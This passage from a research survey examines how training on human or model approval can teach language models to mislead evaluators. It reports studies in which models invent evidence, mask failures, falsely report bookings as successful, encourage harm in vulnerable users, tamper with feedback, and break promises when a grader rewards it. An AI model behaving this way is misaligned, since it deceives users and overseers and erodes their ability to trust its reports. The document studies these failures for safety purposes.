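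Lang and colleagues call the case unrealistic because people rarely know a policy in such detail. Even when they do, the result doesn't match how RLHF works. It compares whole policies, each rated by someone who knows that policy, whereas RLHF compares individual outputs and then adjusts the policy while the scores stay fixed.

Suppose the current policy masks half the time and attempts a repair half the time, and the evaluator knows this. Out of 100 pages, 50 are masked and fast, 30 are repaired and fast, and 20 are still slow. A fast page therefore has a 30/80 = 0.375 chance of having been repaired, and the evaluator gives it a score of 5. The average score over all 100 pages is 4, which equals their average true value, so the evaluator does not overrate the pages on average. But each masked page scores 5, while attempted repairs score an average of 3, so a policy trained on these scores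 will mask more often. As it does, a well-informed evaluator lowers the score of a fast page towards 2, at which point masking still scores 2 and attempting a repair averages 1.2.

The evaluator can't fix this by reasoning better, because it sees the same thing in both cases. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which a good action and a mediocre one look identical except that the good one sometimes fails visibly. They show that no rule for choosing between the evaluator's observations would give the good action the highest reward. If fast pages score higher than slow ones, the policy learns to mask, and if slow pages score higher, it learns to leave pages slow. The evaluator needs more information, for example from timing the query.

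The objection therefore answers the concern about persuasion but not the one about masking. If evaluators know the policy, it gains no extra reward from teaching them something false, but it can still gain reward by making bad work look good. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, made a similar distinction in an interview with the podcaster Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. He said the problem would not arise if people always knew how good the outcome was, but that even people who reason perfectly can lack the evidence to tell. His example is a robot that goes into a room without a camera to work.

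Real evaluators also have to form their expectations before training has finished, and those expectations affect what the policy becomes. Filan pointed out that an evaluator who thinks deception is 80% likely will get a policy that wastes effort on proving itself, while one who thinks it is 1% likely will get a policy that deceives. Either way, the expectation turns out to be wrong. The most accurate belief is not always the most useful one for training either. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent that moved at random 10% of the time ended up with an average return of 1.47 when raters knew about this, and 3.11 when they wrongly assumed it never slipped. For agents that slipped more often, accurate beliefs worked better. (Lang and colleagues, and a later paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), consider building the evaluator's beliefs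 into the training method instead.)

The objection is stronger when two AI systems compete. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who must choose between two speakers. One is an expert who knows the truth, the other is a "quack" who knows nothing, and each wants only to be chosen. Their main application is a person comparing two chatbots' answers. The judge has a rough private signal of the truth and rejects any speaker whose message is too far from that signal to be true. If both messages could be true, the judge favours the more extreme one, which stops speakers from gaining by choosing moderate messages to avoid rejection. In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth.

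The quack still wins fairly often. If the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 and the judge's signal is off by at most 0.5, the quack's message passes the test about 42% of the time. When it passes, the judge can do no better than guess, so the judge picks the expert about 79% of the time overall.

The result also relies on conditions that RLHF often lacks. It assumes that exactly one speaker is an expert, whereas developers usually compare several responses from the same policy, all of which may mask the delay. It also assumes that the judge knows what strategy each kind of speaker follows. Most importantly, it assumes that the judge knows how the private signal relates to the truth, and that nothing the speakers say can change this understanding. In the web-page example, by contrast, the evaluator's signal is the fast load, and the false lesson changes what the evaluator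 thinks it means.

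## Evidence from models trained against a fixed reward

The web-page example shows what a policy could gain by misleading its evaluator, but not whether training would produce such a policy. Wen and colleagues tested this in a widely cited experiment, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained language models by RLHF without asking them to mislead anyone, then had people judge outputs from before and after training. In 2026, other researchers examined the code and found that the training had left out information needed to do one of the tasks, which changes what the results mean.

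### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task was the question answering described earlier, with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The second task used programming problems, which had 34 unit tests on average. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the result, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

Wen and colleagues used three rewards, each of which stayed fixed while a policy trained on it:

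- **Question answering, task-specific reward:** a reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind.
- **Question answering, general reward:** a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts.
- **Programming:** a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

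The programming rule imitates how people check code. In a pilot, evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

The human evaluators were more careful than many raters. For question answering, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork and kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial. These evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programming, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators gave their confidence that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

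| | Question answering, general reward | Question answering, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rate covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

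Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so these averages did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators also put at least as much effort into checking the trained policy's answers. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

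Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a reward for outputs that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and the remaining wrong outputs misled people much less often. In question answering, evaluators found these policies' arguments unconvincing and often chose "unsure". The persuasiveness therefore came from rewards that imitated human approval, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### How wrong answers won approval

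Evaluators wrote down their reasons, and Wen and colleagues used these to work out what had changed.

The policy invented evidence before and after training, but the later inventions were more convincing. Evaluators had often dismissed the earlier ones as irrelevant or nonsensical. In one example, the trained policy had to defend the false answer that moving funds to open-access journals would bring publishers more money. It invented quotations from studies, with figures in the billions, and the evaluator agreed because of the statistics. The figures described benefits to national economies, so they would not have supported the answer even if they had been real. The policy also quoted real fragments of the passage out of context, which could mislead even evaluators who looked them up.

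After training, arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent. Before, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by supporting the other, and evaluators noticed. The ratings in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggested that training would remove such contradictions without correcting the wrong answers, and that seems to have happened here.

Wen and colleagues also report subtle "causal fallacies", a term that could suggest evaluators were learning false beliefs about causes, but the mistake in their main example is about the meaning of a word. The trained policy's argument reads like a chain of causes, in which hybrid journals let authors pay to make an article free and therefore practise "green" open access. "Green" refers to free copies outside a journal.

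The programming policy wrote no explanations. Its wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the starting policy's wrong programs usually failed the first. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. For one problem, the starting policy's program passed 58% of the official tests and the trained policy's program passed only 33%. The evaluator spotted a missing condition in the first program by reading it, but couldn't follow the second. The evaluator then wrote three tests for the second program, and it passed them all.

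The programming result is therefore evidence about masking that involves no explanation. A program that passes simple tests gives evaluators the sign of success they look for, as does a page that loads immediately.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had meant to build on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they repeated the question-answering training with the general reward and got a similar result, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But each of their policies gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had published already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

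The cause was in the code. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but never the story the question was about. The policy received only the first 482 or so tokens of the story, roughly a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still settled the questions, it answered no for 86 to 88% of them.

A policy that answered every remaining question correctly and guessed the rest would have been right about 56 or 57% of the time, so honest work could earn very little extra reward. The reward model could not have detected that work anyway, because it did not have the story and could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

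The paper's main text doesn't mention either problem. An appendix leaves the story out of its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy was given part of it. Readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

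### What the re-run leaves open

To find out which repair mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning but removed the story, as in the original. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so learning the task required the full story. But reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not come back.

Removing the information did not bring the reward hacking back, which fits badly with the summary by Chandna and colleagues, where they blame the reward hacking entirely on missing information. The fall in accuracy in the original experiment probably also depended on the older model, or on having it answer before reasoning. They had limited computing time and did not test these separately.

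Their definition is also narrower than the one Wen and colleagues use, which requires only that the reward improves substantially and correctness does not. By that standard, the run without the story still looks like reward hacking, because its reward rose while its accuracy stayed near chance. In the re-run, the policy probably learned the task when it and the reward model had the story, and learned to earn reward without doing it when they did not.

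The re-run covers one of the three original cases. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a policy with the task-specific reward, although that reward model also lacked the story. For programming, they found that the training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not test how much this mattered.

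These experiments also had no human evaluators. The repaired policy still gave the wrong answer 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing those answers were. This matters because a policy can become more accurate overall while its remaining mistakes become harder to spot.

### Is missing information realistic?

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because people who check a model's work often can't read everything it relies on. Judges in earlier experiments had not read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help in deciding whether an argument was true, and that developers would normally treat a reward model's lack of access to the story as a bug.

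The training exaggerated a real limit on what evaluators can check. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,800 words and takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so an evaluator with three minutes could read about a fifth of it. But the evaluator could still search for a quotation and find that it was invented, which the reward model could never do.

The dispute over how the policies came to write as they did does not affect the measurements of how their answers influenced readers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the full passage, had a financial incentive to be right and did not know which version had written each answer, yet the trained policy's wrong answers fooled them far more often. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary, competent RLHF would produce such a policy.

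This evidence does support the narrower claim that missing information may itself be why persuasion earns reward. In the web-page example, masking earned reward because the evaluator could not tell a masked page from a repaired one and the policy often failed at real repairs. Both conditions were extreme here, since the reward model could not tell right answers from wrong ones and the policy usually had no way to find the right one. If missing information is the cause, the risk is greatest where no one has that information, because developers cannot simply supply it.

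Chandna and colleagues agree that the general danger is real, and point out that training on feedback from users rather than paid raters has already misled people in real products.

### An assistant that has the facts

In the original experiment, neither the policy nor the reward model had the story. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case in which only the person lacked information. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true.

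In their experiment, an assistant helps a shopper choose between three products. The shopper wants a particular feature but can see only the prices. The researchers varied the assistant's data about the cheapest product, then compared the claims of a small model, Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

| What the assistant's data said | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
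|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant was given the right answer, and false claims still rose by 56 percentage points. So training can make a policy misleading even when the policy has the correct information, and here the shopper's inability to check the claims was enough for that to happen.

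Liang and colleagues conclude that training increased deception more when the assistant had no information. That increase was larger in percentage points (64 versus 56) but smaller relative to the starting rate, with deception rising to about four times its original rate versus almost six. The two effects are better treated as similar.

The model had not simply lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities it gave to each option as a measure of its internal belief. They then calculated

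index = 1 − |correlation between internal belief and stated claim|.

An index of 0 means that the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly or, like a consistent liar's, perfectly reverse them. An index of 1 means that claims and beliefs are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29, so the model's claims became less closely related to its own estimate of the truth.

Satisfaction rose at the same time, with more than 80% of responses earning the top rating after training. The use of true but misleading statements also rose, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Each of these statements also became more harmful, reducing the value that users got from their choices by about 0.49 on the study's scale before training and 0.89 afterwards. The harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. A shopper who checked every statement would catch the unsupported claims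 but miss the misleading true ones, much as Burkovskaya and Starkov's careful employee is misled by a true fact about job tenure.

The figures for misleading statements are less certain than those in the table. A language model labelled the text. People who labelled the same kinds of text barely agreed with one another, although the model matched their majority 70 to 90% of the time. The increases were also much smaller, roughly 4 to 10 points, on two other sets of prompts that were not about shopping.

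### When the judge is a model

Written reasoning can also sway the language models that developers use as judges.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge answers to factual questions, first seeing only the answer and then also the reasoning that had led to it. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had written the answers, and only 23.2% were right. The paper reports each kind of error as a share of all answers. Dividing by the number of wrong or right answers gives these rates for four of the judges:

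| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weakest judge accepted almost anything that came with reasoning. The strong judges were more selective, as Tu and colleagues say, but they also became harsher on right answers. Reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall accuracy as a judge from 76% to 84%, largely because most of the answers were wrong, which favours a strict judge.

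In training, a policy's incentive to answer correctly depends on how much more often the judge approves right answers than wrong ones. When shown only the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted right answers 62 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When it also saw the reasoning, the difference fell to 48 points. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 35 to 10. Of these four judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved, from 46 to 52. So reasoning usually reduced the advantage a policy gained from answering correctly, even when it made the judge less likely to accept wrong answers.

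A stronger writer changed the picture. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge became more willing to accept them.

Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% when these facts came at the start, and to 39% when they came at the end. The answers and the original reasoning stayed the same, so the judges were responding in part to how smoothly the text read.

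Two other papers report similar results. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), rewriting only an AI agent's account of its reasoning, not its actions, raised judges' false positive rates by up to 90%. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that model judges overrate the completeness of reasoning with missing steps.

The experiments above changed the text by hand or took it from existing models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead let persuasive text emerge from training. They treated one large model's scores as the standard of quality, trained smaller models to imitate those scores, and used the smaller models as fixed judges. Some judges gave a score straight away and others reasoned first.

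Policies trained with non-reasoning judges soon learned to exploit them. The judges' scores kept rising while the standard's scores fell, so the researchers could see the problem. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with both their judges and the standard, even though the researchers had instructed the standard to look for attempts to win high scores dishonestly. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that some of these policies had learned to invent justifications for poor responses. The justifications also earned high scores from a different model that grades a public benchmark, where a small policy ranked above far more capable systems on creative writing.

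This result avoids the main objection to Wen and colleagues' experiment. The judges saw the whole request and response, and the policies could write ordinary answers, but the judges could not check whether the justifications were true. The result is also a warning about using a second evaluator as a safeguard, since an explanation that exploits a weakness shared by both evaluators will pass both.

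### Versions of o3 that followed their grader

Some models also learn during training to take account of what is grading them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that rewarded capabilities and included no safety training.

Watching such a model behave well reveals little, because a model that follows its developers' intentions acts the same as one that only pleases its grader while the grader is right. Friedl and colleagues' weather-reporting AI posed the same problem. The researchers therefore made what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want. They trained one copy of a version on invented memos, articles and papers describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty.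 They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. If the two copies behave differently, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

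| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early version when the documents said that honesty earned reward, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Training had made the model's honesty depend much more on its beliefs about what the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

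The researchers found the same trend with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices between those three changed comparatively little, so it had not just become more obedient in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, gives an example from the late version. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

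The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the graders were automated. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The study suggests that o3 adjusted its own behaviour to suit a grader, but not that it tried to change what the grader believed. Still, a model that adjusts its behaviour like this could also choose its explanations to suit whoever rates them. It could do so even for a new kind of evaluator, before training had found the right wording by trial and error.

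### Beliefs that nobody measured

None of the studies cited here measured evaluators' causal beliefs before and after a policy was trained on their ratings. Wen and colleagues recorded approval and confidence, and Liang and colleagues recorded satisfaction and the quality of users' choices. Højmark and colleagues studied influence in the opposite direction by changing what a model believed about its grader.

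Wen and colleagues' results could not have shown such a change indirectly, either, because each evaluator judged outputs from both the starting policy and the trained one. An evaluator who had learned a false general rule from one of the trained policy's arguments would have applied it to the starting policy's outputs too, and the difference between the two would have shrunk. The questions also varied too much for such a rule to apply often, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

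The programming result shows that a policy can increase its reward without changing anyone's beliefs. The evaluators in the pilot already trusted programs that passed a few simple tests, and the reward reflected that habit before training began. The policy only had to write programs that passed such tests. If evaluators had become more trusting over time, the policy would have gained nothing, because the reward never included their new verdicts.

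## When the same people keep giving feedback

An evaluator can carry a lesson from one judgement to the next, as the property experts in Bauer and colleagues' study did. However, Fan and colleagues found that trust in the AI itself hardly carried over. Whether a policy gains from a lasting change in an evaluator depends on who gives the next rating and on whether the training algorithm makes the earlier explanation more likely because of the later reward.

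Many lessons don't need that credit. In the web-page example, the lesson that a fast page has no fault left raised the score of its own response from 6 to 9.2, so training would favour it even if nobody rated a second page. But if the evaluator found the lesson tedious and took off 5 points, the response would score 4.2, which is 1.8 less than without the lesson. Training would then favour the lesson only if it also credited the lesson with the 3.2 points it adds to some later page.

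### Four ways to collect feedback

| Arrangement | Can today's explanation raise tomorrow's reward? | Would training credit the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted once and frozen | No | There is nothing to credit |
| Repeated rounds with the same raters | Yes, through the next reward model | Usually not |
| Long conversations rated at the end | Yes, within the conversation | Yes |
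| Users' own approval | Yes, if the user comes back | Not from clicks on single responses, but yes from measures such as return visits |

When the reward model is frozen, no evaluator reads what the policy writes during training. What evaluators learned from the original comparisons may have affected their ratings, and the reward model was trained on those ratings, but the policy can't influence them any further.

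Raters who learned in round one to treat fast pages as repaired will favour fast pages in round two, and the new reward model will score masking higher. Training then reinforces masking rather than the explanation that taught raters the rule. Such explanations could still become more common if the policy mostly writes them alongside masked pages, because rewarding the whole response reinforces both.

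Collecting one rating at the end of a conversation removes this obstacle. If a user asks for ten repairs and then rates the whole conversation, a lesson in the first reply affects how they judge all ten, and the algorithm credits the rating to every reply. Freezing the reward model doesn't help. If it was trained on ratings of whole conversations, it may already have learned that conversations with an early lesson score well.

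Training on users' approval varies most in how much of the assistant's behavior it rewards. A thumbs-up rewards one response, but a measure such as how often the user returns over the next month rewards everything the assistant did beforehand.

### Feedback that an agent can move

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that an agent cannot interfere with its own reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent whose actions change the state of the world and earn rewards, by adding a way for the feedback to go wrong.

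At each step, an agent in state S takes an action and may also put a question K to whoever supplies its feedback. The true answer is D = δ(S, K), but the agent receives

c(S′, K, D),

where S′ is the state after the action and c is the corruption function. Because c depends on S′, an action can distort the feedback on itself and, if the change in the world lasts, the feedback on later actions too. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant whose user is part of the state. Here c is the gap between what the user reports and what they would prefer if nobody had manipulated them.

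REALab is a simulated 3D world that works the same way. An agent collects apples, and its reward is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor. If the agent pushes the "offset" block, it spoils only the current reading, because the simulator puts that block back in place for the next one. If it pushes the "base" block, it also spoils every later reading, because the simulator places the offset block relative to where the base used to be. Likewise, a false claim about one web page spoils only the current feedback, but a false lesson about all web pages also spoils the feedback that evaluators give later.

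Kumar and colleagues describe how three agents behaved:

- An agent trained on its observed reward went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples.
- An agent trained to imitate demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone.
- An agent that maximised advice about the value of its next action collected apples until it happened to be beside a block, then picked the block up and carried it around.

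In some experiments, the blocks were too far away for agents to discover that moving them helped, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. Language models don't have this problem when they explain their work, because every explanation goes directly to the person who gives the feedback.

The blocks are also a crude model of a person because moving the base adds the same amount to every later reading, which would cancel out if an evaluator were comparing two responses. But a causal lesson raises the score of fast pages only, so it can change which response wins. Kumar and colleagues list this selective corruption among the things their blocks can't represent.

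They also note that learning only from data collected beforehand leaves an agent little or no chance to tamper. They expect real systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which brings the chance back. (A remedy called decoupled approval leaves the alternation in place but separates the action a policy takes from the action it gets feedback on.)

### Evaluators whose standards change

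REALab's formal model has one true reward, and feedback about it can be wrong. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead let the reward function change. They write the reward as R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge. An action can change θ as well as the world. In the web-page example, θ is the evaluator's confidence q that a fast page has been repaired, and the reward for a fast page is 2 + 8q.

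In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates this −100 at first, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates the same action +100. His ratings add up to 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so if the system maximizes this total over three or more steps, its best policy is to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple deterministic case in which influence cannot be undone. If the long-run average reward is higher after influencing the person than under any policy that leaves them alone, then every optimal policy influences them once the horizon (the number of steps whose reward counts) is long enough. Similar reasoning applies to the web page. Masking averages 9.2 per page after the lesson, and no policy averages more than 6 before it, so over enough pages the extra reward outweighs any fixed loss from giving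 the lesson.

The paper compares eight ways of deciding which version of the person should judge each action. Three of them roughly match the arrangements in the table:

- **Initial reward** uses the person's standards at the start, much like a frozen reward model.
- **Real-time reward** uses the standards they have at each moment, as when a recommender system counts clicks.
- **Final reward** uses the standards they end up with, as when someone rates a finished conversation.

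Carroll and colleagues compare InstructGPT's method to both final reward and a one-step objective. Both comparisons make sense because the rater judges a response after it has affected them, and no later rating counts.

Shortening the horizon removes some incentives because the agent has time for fewer kinds of influence and less chance to recover any reward it gives up to exert them. But it also creates other incentives because the agent ignores later harms. For example, clickbait gets immediate clicks even though it erodes users' trust, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

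Fitting a new reward model won't necessarily correct the problem either. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and a new model of his preferences will reflect that. A new model fitted to feedback from raters who believe the lesson about fast pages will likewise reflect their belief, unless developers bring in people who never read the lesson.

Carroll and colleagues find none of the eight objectives satisfactory. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. This is partly because nobody can say which version of Bob is right about what Bob should watch. False causal beliefs are easier to judge. Whether the query is still slow is a matter of fact, and an evaluator who thinks a masked page is repaired is mistaken. Carroll and colleagues' formalism doesn't distinguish these cases,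 because θ combines beliefs with preferences. REALab's formalism does, because a false lesson widens the gap between feedback and true reward, while a true lesson can narrow it.

### Planning and selection

A policy could plan to change its evaluators, writing a lesson because it predicts the lesson will make them more generous next week. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested took account of what their grader would reward, but the tests didn't involve changing the grader's beliefs.

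Selection doesn't require any such prediction, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common whatever produced the reward. REALab's advice-following agent tampered with a block because collecting apples had brought it close to one, not because it had planned a route there.

Selection can also produce behaviour that looks planned. Carroll and colleagues analyse a recommender system that always picks the item with the highest predicted long-term result, such as total viewing time in a session. The system chooses one item at a time, without planning a sequence. Its developers repeatedly retrain the predictor on the new data. If the predictions become accurate enough, this process reaches the same policy as reinforcement learning that directly maximises the long-term result.

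Suppose an assistant chose its replies by their predicted effect on a user's approval over the following month. Users who read the false lesson about fast pages would approve of more replies that month, so the predicted effect of replies containing the lesson would rise. The assistant would then write the lesson more often, even though no part of the system represented what users believe about web pages. This could be slow, because one sentence would have a small effect compared with everything else that happens in a month. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates are hard to get and that real users and systems keep changing.

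Their definition of influence deliberately covers both planning and selection. A policy influences someone if that person's standards develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing, whether or not anything in the training aimed at that change.

### Models trained to please simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training on approval would produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained for safety, and had other language models play its users and give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained Llama on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

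Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false reports stopped, but the model began to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is closer to the concern about explanations, because the model gave users a reason to want something else.

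In another setting, an early reply could affect a later rating. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and made a decision. They then rated the rest of the conversation partly by how that decision had turned out. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Training had rewarded the model for changing users' decisions because doing so raised its rating in the next exchange.

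In the best-known result, Williams and colleagues trained a model on conversations resembling therapy, in which only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Those users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm with them and to behave properly with the rest, even when the backgrounds didn't say that the users were gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data improved the scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

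Paid raters are harder to target in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it and can only use what works on raters in general. Raters who talk with the model are an exception, because they reveal things about themselves.

These experiments do not show a policy gaining reward from a lasting change in a user, because each simulated user started fresh and the main conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but training was unstable at that length, so we can infer little from the result about what better methods would do.

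Later work has mostly supported the distinction between users and paid raters. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant became misleading when it was trained to satisfy users. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, which Carroll also worked on, weakened the main evidence that models learn to mislead paid raters.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is an example of how approval signals operate with real users. According to OpenAI, the rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. The full withdrawal began on Monday and took about a day.

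OpenAI believes the new reward for users' clicks and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said before release that the model felt slightly off. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it gave the favourable user trial more weight than those doubts.

That decision was also a form of selection. A trial with users measures the combined effect of everything a version does while people use it, so a version that made its users less critical would do better in the trial. The company would then be more likely to release it, even if the training algorithm had never credited any single reply for the change in users. OpenAI doesn't report that this happened, and the model was fully available for only a few days, which left little time for users' standards to shift and then affect further training.

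OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users come to regret, just as longer horizons may help with clickbait, but not with false beliefs that users never discover. Someone who still wrongly thinks their web page was repaired will stay satisfied, so a long-term measure would credit the explanation that convinced them.

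### How long a changed belief lasts

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is the closest thing to a field test of repeated influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot service, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

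The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments had an effect of about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation had an effect of about 21 points.

Velez and colleagues measured the 21 points immediately after the open conversation, so the comparison doesn't show that persuasion fades. Much of the difference comes from how rarely and briefly the covert chatbot mentioned basic income. It raised the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the covert effect, to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the open one. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212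 in the open one.

Repeating the covert arguments didn't seem to make them more persuasive. Participants in the top third for openings in their earlier conversations received 1.87 covert arguments on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. The effect may also fade over time. It was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours and 0.059 among those who had one in the last week. These groups differ in how they used the chatbot, so the pattern is only suggestive.

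In a side experiment on how long such effects last, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% of the effect remained, though both figures are uncertain. Changed beliefs also lasted for ten days in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports effects that lasted up to 21 days, but only when the AI argued against people's views.

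These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on later rounds of rating. Suppose round two comes three weeks after round one, a third of the raters return, and they keep 60% of the change in their belief about fast pages. The average score of a fast page would then rise by 3.2 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.64 points, a fifth of the original effect. Within a single session, raters see the next page minutes later, so nearly all of the 3.2 points could remain.

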